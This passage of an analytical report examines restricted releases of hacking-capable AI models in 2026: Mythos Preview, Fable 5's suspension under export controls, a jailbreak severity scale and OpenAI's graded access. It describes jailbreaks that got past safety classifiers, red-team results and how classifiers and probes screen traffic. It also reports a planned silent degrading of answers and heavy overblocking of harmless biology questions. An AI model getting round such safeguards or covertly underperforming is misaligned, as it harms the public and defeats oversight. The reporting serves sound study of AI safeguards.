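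So a well-equipped group could already make up for a weaker model with expertise and hardware. Mythos Preview let an attacker do without much of both, because it needed only a short instruction and access to the code. Restricting it would hinder people who lack the skill to make up for a weaker model more than it would hinder a capable state agency. Riegler and colleagues call restriction necessary but not sufficient, which fits this evidence better than the view that it was pointless.

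### Computing capacity and publicity

A company might restrict a model because it lacks the computers to serve the public, and cite safety instead. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint". Outsiders could do little to check either claim. The officials were talking about a later expansion, so their view is at most indirect evidence about the decision of 7 April.

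The restriction was good publicity, as Willison noted while defending it. In *Fail Safe*, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ asked whether the restriction was just hype and judged that there was plenty of substance behind the caution. It reported that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the threat. The meeting shows that officials took the danger seriously, but Anthropic had briefed the government, so their alarm was not wholly independent of the company's account.

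RTÉ also noted that the model might serve as a sales pitch to the US government, which was then in a legal fight with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### From about 50 organisations to about 200

In late April Anthropic wanted to give access to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected on grounds of security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The public knew of the objection only through press reports, first from The Wall Street Journal and then from Bloomberg, which cited an anonymous official. The government was also not a neutral judge. It and Anthropic had only recently begun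 to repair relations after the military dispute, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

Five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced a larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. It invited about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications, provided each met its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks, but did not mention the reported objection or what had resolved it.

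According to the same post, rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and might release their models without safeguards against misuse. Some outside evidence made a short lead plausible. Mosk cites an AI Security Institute finding that leading Chinese open-weights models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

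Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced defensive tools. Even after the expansion, Glasswing served about 200. The programme could give a head start to the makers of widely used software, whose fixes protect everyone who installs them, but it could not equip most of the organisations that would need the tools. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader verification programme with three levels of access.

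### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Partners disagreed about how much checking the results needed. Cloudflare considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos Preview alongside two other models, saw a false-alarm rate of about 30% across its products, which fell after the company taught the models about the systems they were searching. Anthropic's update quoted the security firm XBOW as praising the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision". Axios reported that XBOW also found the model less powerful at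 validating exploits, and that it sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws in them. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 91% to be real flaws and 62% to be as serious as the model had estimated. If the same share of the unchecked findings were serious, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

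That is 14% of the serious flaws reported and about 2% of those the scan had probably found. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had confirmed fixes for 97 of 1,596, or 6%.

Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the low number of repairs and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic could reasonably answer part of this, because finders conventionally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that attackers cannot use the details before a repair exists, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic also thought it had missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But it conceded that the problem was partly real, because maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

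These were Anthropic's latest published counts when it released Fable 5 less than three weeks later. By then, far more flaws had been found than repaired during the restricted period. A defender's knowledge of a flaw improves security only if it leads to a repair before an attacker finds the same flaw.

### What Mosk measured

Mosk's study used public records to follow what happened next. Its 13 firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join at any stage. For some questions Mosk also used 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, but only up to May, because some may have joined in the June expansion.

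The method compares changes rather than levels. Suppose a firm with access goes from 20 disclosed flaws a month to 50, while a firm without access goes from 4 to 5. The first has multiplied its disclosures by 2.5 and the second by 1.25, so the method credits access with a doubling. Mosk estimated the equation

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access,

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences between firms, and the month effect absorbs whatever happened to all of them at once. The remaining term, β, measures how much more disclosures grew at firms with access. Mosk's main estimate of β is 0.784. Reversing the logarithm gives e^0.784, or about 2.2, so disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. That amounts to about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average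 of 29.

| Comparison | β | Disclosures multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, October 2025 to September 2026 | 0.784 | 2.2 |
| Chinese firms from January 2024, allowing for an existing upward trend | 0.687 | 2.0 |
| Chinese firms, counting access to Opus 4.6 separately | 0.486 | 1.6 |
| Large non-Chinese firms, October 2025 to May 2026 | 0.339 | 1.4 |
| Chinese firms, with a pretended launch one year earlier | −0.034 | 1.0 |

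The last row is a check on the method. Nothing happened in April 2025, and the method duly finds nothing.

The additional flaws seem to have mattered, since the rise was largest among high-impact flaws, which increased about two and a half times. The firms' own security teams went from publishing about 4 of their own finds a month to 32, as one would expect if the firms were using a new tool. Other companies also received an unplanned benefit, because independent researchers who had specialised in the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and more in other companies' code. Part of that shift may have begun before the launch.

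Mosk found that repairs did not slow, but this finding covers only flaws that were both fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms together disclosed roughly 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic's partners, a larger group, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. There may therefore have been a large backlog of flaws that did not appear in public records.

### Whether attackers lost ground

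The number of exploited flaws did not change when Mosk compared the partners with the large non-Chinese firms. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but that may not mean attackers were less successful.

Both can be true because the share depends on how many flaws firms disclose. If firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, the share is 1.4%. If a new model then helps firms disclose another 1,200 that no attacker is using, the share drops to 0.6%, even though attackers still exploit 14 flaws. Mosk calls this effect dilution and describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established".

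The unchanged number is still mildly good news. Publishing a flaw can help attackers because many users are slow to install fixes, but Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. Exploitation is rare, however, so the data are too limited to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks on the partners' products, though they can rule out a doubling.

The number of zero-days, which in Mosk's study are flaws that attackers were already using when the flaws became public, did not change either. A fall would have been the best sign that defenders had got ahead. Mosk points out that attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's zero-days before the launch, so any such benefit would take longer to appear.

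### How much to credit to Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose partners that included some of the world's largest software makers. They had more code to search and more staff to act on the results than most companies, and they received free credits. A hospital or a small software firm would probably not have got the same results with the same model. The records also do not show whether users installed the fixes.

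Another problem with the comparison with Chinese firms is that they also lacked access to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February to customers in the countries it serves. When Mosk counted access to Opus 4.6 separately, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 0.784 to 0.486, which means a rise of about 63% instead of 120%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was similar, at 0.452. This supports Epoch AI's view that models already on sale were good at finding flaws. But the correction may go too far, because it attributes to Opus 4.6 the rise that began in March, when the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview.

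Relative to February, the monthly estimates were 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of official access, and between 0.48 and 1.06 afterwards. Much of the measured gain therefore appeared after Fable 5 had reached the public, when the partners could also use newer Claude models that remained closed to the Chinese firms. Some of the later disclosures must have come from work done in April and May, since a firm usually repairs a flaw before publishing it, but the data do not show which ones.

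Mosk's results are good evidence for giving defenders a powerful model, but much weaker evidence for keeping it from everyone else. The study compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not, and attackers had no access in either case. Measuring what the restriction prevented would require knowing how many attacks would have followed a general release in April, which nobody tested.

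## Claude Fable 5, released, suspended and restored in June and July 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards it called "now robust enough for a general release". On 2 June it had written that it had not yet developed such safeguards, so either the work was nearly finished by then or the company lowered its standard.

Dates in the new model's system card suggest that work on the safeguards was well advanced. By 5 June, contestants in a public competition had made about 100,000 attempts to get past the classifier that Fable 5 uses. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, needed five days to adapt an attack to the launch version of the safeguards, so it probably had that version by about 4 June. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. Most of the safeguards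 therefore probably existed when Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop them.

That doesn't show that they met the standard Anthropic had in mind. To check, an outsider would need a pass mark written down before the tests and dated results for each version of the safeguards. Anthropic published neither. In the system card, it said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is a usable standard, but Anthropic published it together with the results. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, another set of internal rules, didn't supply a pass mark either. Under that framework, the model fell into the lower of two tiers of cyber risk, and Anthropic described the extra safeguards as voluntary.

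Anthropic clearly did change one part of the standard. On 2 June it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it released on 9 June were deliberately imprecise, and it explained in the system card that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner. Precision mostly protects honest users from needless blocks, so giving it up hurts customers more than it endangers the public. Giving it up also makes the one-week turnaround easier to believe.

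Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the launch came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to go public. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

### How the release worked

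Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Only Project Glasswing's partners could use that model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

The case for general release depended entirely on the safeguards, because the underlying model, Mythos 5, was at least as dangerous as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. In Anthropic's test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude model then on general sale. Britain's AI Security Institute found early versions of Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. It also tested models on a new simulated network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model completed all 23 steps, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than any other.

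According to Anthropic's system card, the cybersecurity safeguards screen all traffic with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a classifier, which decides whether to block them. If it blocks one in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who use the model in their own programs get a refusal by default, but can have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

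Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model). A fourth safeguard covers requests that would speed up the development of rival frontier models. Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5 less effective at such work without telling the user. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. Secret weakening would have made the model harder for outsiders to evaluate, because they could not have told a poor answer from one that had been deliberately weakened. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced this approach with a visible switch to an Opus model.

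Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifier to block far more than it considered dangerous. In a later post Anthropic sorted requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifier should always block;
- high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or testing a company's defences by breaking in, which it should also block for now;
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, many of which it allows;
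- benign uses, such as debugging, which it should allow.

Blocking many requests from the two safer groups creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who gets a little way past the classifier can then get answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

Anthropic's early data showed that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this figure doesn't measure how often they triggered correctly. The rate also varied widely between users. At launch the classifiers blocked almost every question about biology, so a biologist might hardly have been able to use Fable 5 for work.

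Anthropic also began storing all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other cloud providers. This lets it look for attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless alone. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, and acknowledged that the rule caused problems with business customers.

### Who tested the safeguards

All the results below come from Anthropic's system card, although the British institute wrote its own summary there. Anthropic ran the competitions with Gray Swan, a company that organises such contests.

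| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | An exploit for a Firefox flaw |
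| AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one |

No tester found a universal jailbreak. In its launch post, Anthropic emphasized that competitors had worked for "over 1,000 hours" without finding one. It estimated those hours from the number of attempts in the public competition, in which people attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, but CyberScoop, a security news site, described them as 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5.

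Opus 4.8 was a reasonable stand-in because it ran behind the same classifier and the tasks were easy enough for it, but its probe was different. The 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours average 36 seconds each, so many must have been brief. The contestants could not automate their attacks on a large scale or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic listed these limits itself.

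Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but 5% against Fable 5. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger than the old ones. Anthropic argued that the remaining 5% was not a serious weakness because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

An unnamed outside partner reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The British institute developed its own jailbreak and got answers to single questions about attacks within a few hours. Fable 5 may have been well protected against people who copy published jailbreaks, but less well protected against experts.

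The institute got further against the launch safeguards than Fable 5's other outside testers, and it was still testing when the model went on sale. After two more days' work, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, and it thought that changing its method might produce complete attacks. It warned that its testing window had been short and that the time it needed didn't measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. Anthropic mentioned this progress in the launch post but released the model without waiting for the outcome. Anyone applying Anthropic's own standard of several days of expert attack would have wanted that result before release.

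### The suspension of 12 June

The public had Fable 5 for three days. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, found a way to prompt the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

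On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Lutnick used export controls, the rules that normally stop companies from selling sensitive technology abroad. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls their use on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off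 for everyone, including Glasswing's defenders, who had been using Mythos 5.

The legal basis was uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it was unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. On 18 June Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter asking the Commerce Department how it evaluated advanced models and what distinguished these two from others.

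### The government's reasons

Officials did not give a consistent reason. David Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks also said the government had acted reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 would soon return. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

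Another official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could fix the jailbreak Sacks described, but no change to its classifiers would strengthen the government's systems. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave a further reason for the decision, the suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. Nolan says Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had for this, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

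The fullest account on the record came from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, at a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Kessler attributed the decision to the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the rules did not require them to. S&P Global's report contains no test results, so the public still could not compare the government's evaluation with Anthropic's.

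The two sides also disagreed about what the government had known before the launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had explicit approval to release Fable 5. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test the model. An official objected that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. That was true, but Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the possibility at launch, and the same objection would apply to any developer, since none claims its model is impossible to jailbreak.

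### What outside experts thought

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions defenders normally ask, and that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report warranted. She was independent of both sides, although Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

Moussouris also signed an open letter with dozens of other security experts. SC Media reported that the group, led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked Lutnick to lift the controls. The signatories argued that the jailbreak had only enabled ordinary security review of code, and that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

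This second argument helped Anthropic in June, but it undermines the company's case for restricting Mythos Preview in April. If the models were not unusually dangerous, neither the restriction nor the government's order had much basis. Anthropic did not adopt the argument, and still maintained that Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model and that Fable 5 was safe because of its safeguards. The British institute's tests give some support to the first claim, since Mythos 5 did better on expert-level hacking tasks than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute tested.

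Other critics worried about the precedent. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, who warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Politicians in France and Britain treated the shutdown as a warning against relying on American companies.

### What Amazon's finding showed

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It thought that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

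Anthropic then gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the same flaws. Anthropic also tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

The result is strong evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report posed little marginal risk, since an attacker could have got them elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique. If the researchers tried it only on easy flaws, weaker models would match the results even if the same prompts could also have drawn out something harder. Settling this would require testing the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic stated that the bypass reached only into the safety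 margin, but it did not describe such a test in its account of the investigation.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to stop the technique, and reported that it blocked more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might reveal information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

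The fix's high block rate for one known technique is little evidence of how well it would block the next one, whether Anthropic or the government was right about the danger. If Anthropic was right that the technique was harmless, blocking it made the public little safer and made the product worse. If the government was right that it was dangerous, pre-launch testers had missed something that Amazon found within days.

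Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to a public verdict from the government's own testers, but it comes from Anthropic's account. If that account is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick shut the models down. That seems inconsistent with Kessler's suggestion that the centre's assessments led to the decision, unless CAISI's view changed after 12 June.

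### The return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the less protected version, to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the controls on Fable 5 remained and that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than classifiers.

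Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, in which he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means a controlled product reaching people who should not have it. Lutnick gave no measurement of that risk before or after the change.

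At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quickly report significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also opened a programme through which researchers can report jailbreaks, and began setting up a team to watch for such reports around the clock. These measures could make the next dispute shorter. But they also mean that several things changed between 12 June and 1 July, including the company's relationship with the government, and outsiders can't tell how much each change mattered.

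### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Glasswing partners, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
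| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works across many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the final level if the sum understates the danger, but may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

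*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied the scale to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before then would rate as severe, because it would have given attackers something they could not get elsewhere. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

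By this reasoning Amazon's finding would probably also be CJS-0, since Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company's preferred scale would then have classed the event that led the government to shut its model down as merely informational. Even if the scale is sound, a government would have reason to want a say in it, and to want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

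The scale also has a weakness common to all measures of marginal risk, in that a jailbreak scores lower as rival models improve, even if it enables the same harm. Anthropic applies the same idea to the classifiers, which aim to block the search for flaws only when other widely available models could not easily find them. Competitors' releases therefore partly determine what Fable 5 is allowed to do.

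### Later changes to access

Anthropic loosened its safeguards most in biology. The restriction in April had been mainly about hacking. For Fable 5, Anthropic added a broad block on biology and chemistry because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons was enough. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear" judgment than for earlier models. The broad block was a precaution against a risk that Anthropic had not measured well, since the experiments behind that judgment were small. One on chemical weapons compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet.

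On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly went through. The classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists could not yet rely on Fable 5. Anthropic said that holding the model back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed its release by weeks or months. It said the new classifier still generally triggered on dangerous requests but gave no figure for how many it missed, so readers cannot tell whether the change made the model less safe.

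Anthropic widened the safety margin for cybersecurity in the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at hacking. It also refined the classifiers so that they wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic said in the Fable 5.1 system card that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This differs from its assurance in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak might score below critical on the new severity scale if it was very hard to discover and use.

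By November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic still kept data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, but it planned an alternative in which automated monitoring would run on records stored on the customer's own systems. Until that was ready, some security customers who already had agreements that Anthropic would store none of their data could keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. This exception removes a safeguard for people using the less restricted model, so its safety depends heavily on how well Anthropic has vetted them.

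The models that answer blocked requests have improved too. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, while Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5 also beat Mythos 5.1 on a test of protein design. In June, risky requests were passed to an Opus model that was far worse at writing exploits. If Anthropic continues to send such requests to its latest Opus model, the protection will depend increasingly on that model's own safeguards.

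## GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's graded access

OpenAI took a different approach from Anthropic to models that are good at hacking. In spring 2026, while Anthropic was keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI sold its general models to everyone, with safeguards that it relaxed for vetted security workers under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasted Anthropic's short list of partners with the thousands of developers to whom OpenAI had offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for defensive security.

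A month later OpenAI also restricted a model, giving GPT-5.5-Cyber only to selected defenders of critical infrastructure. ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race* quotes the company's explanation that a smaller group could study "advanced workflows where specialized access behavior may matter". The explanation is vague, but the restriction did differ from Anthropic's. The public already had GPT-5.5, so OpenAI was mostly restricting permissions, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview altogether in April because it had no safeguards it trusted.

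Claw Times, a news site, described three levels of access:

| Level | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General use under the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Users whose identity and defensive purpose OpenAI had verified | Fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Practice attacks, break-in tests and checks that an exploit works |

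Even at the top level OpenAI still blocked some activity, such as stealing passwords.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) details the requirements for the next generation. Individuals must verify their identity, and organisations can apply for their teams. Individual members must also turn on extra account security or lose access to the models that are best at hacking. The extra security matters because a criminal who steals a vetted user's account also gets that user's permissions. The parallel scheme for biology admits organisations, and OpenAI reviews the institution and the intended use.

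By August OpenAI had divided its cyber programme, now called Daybreak, into two levels. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, the Blue level removes the external cyber safeguards from the main model, which can still refuse some requests. The Red level offers models trained for security research, including exploit development. Safety at both levels depends heavily on vetting, and an identity check cannot establish what a person will do with the model.

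### The White House request

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI had been showing it to the government for about a month when, in late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. The Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 offline about two weeks earlier.

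On 26 June OpenAI opened the models to about 20 companies. Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". In practice, OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

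OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributed the limited preview to the government's request and argued that such a process should not become the default, since it kept the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else. It also justified a phased release on safety grounds, arguing that tests cannot capture every way people might combine a model with other tools. On social media, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so the company's own doubts about the model would probably not have kept it from the public.

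OpenAI rated all three models High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI ran Sol for days at a time against browsers and other widely used software. Sol found promising flaws and built parts of exploits, but never a complete exploit.

Outside testers disagreed somewhat about how far Sol had advanced. In the British AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. The later version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6, so "Mythos-like" seems a fair description. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, judged Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. On Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products,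 Sol solved 19 of 197 and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. Since GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, Irregular's results suggest a smaller added risk from Sol than the institute's do.

### What changed in thirteen days

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. It published one system card with the earlier preview, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and another with the general release, so outsiders can compare the two.

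| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Computing spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | The same figure |
| Success of the best jailbreak found that way, after fixes | 0% | 0% |
| Share of risky cybersecurity test cases that the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| British institute's tests of the safeguards | Not reported | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
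| OpenAI's conclusion about the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general release |

Most of the favourable evidence therefore existed before the preview began. The monitoring system still missed about a fifth of the risky test cases, though OpenAI had deliberately made the cases difficult.

The July card's one new headline finding is that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. OpenAI accepted that this would hinder some honest users and let them retry blocked requests on a weaker model. As with Fable 5's classifiers, the figure doesn't measure how often the blocks were right, and OpenAI did not say how much of the tightening happened during the preview. Altman said the company made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says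 OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

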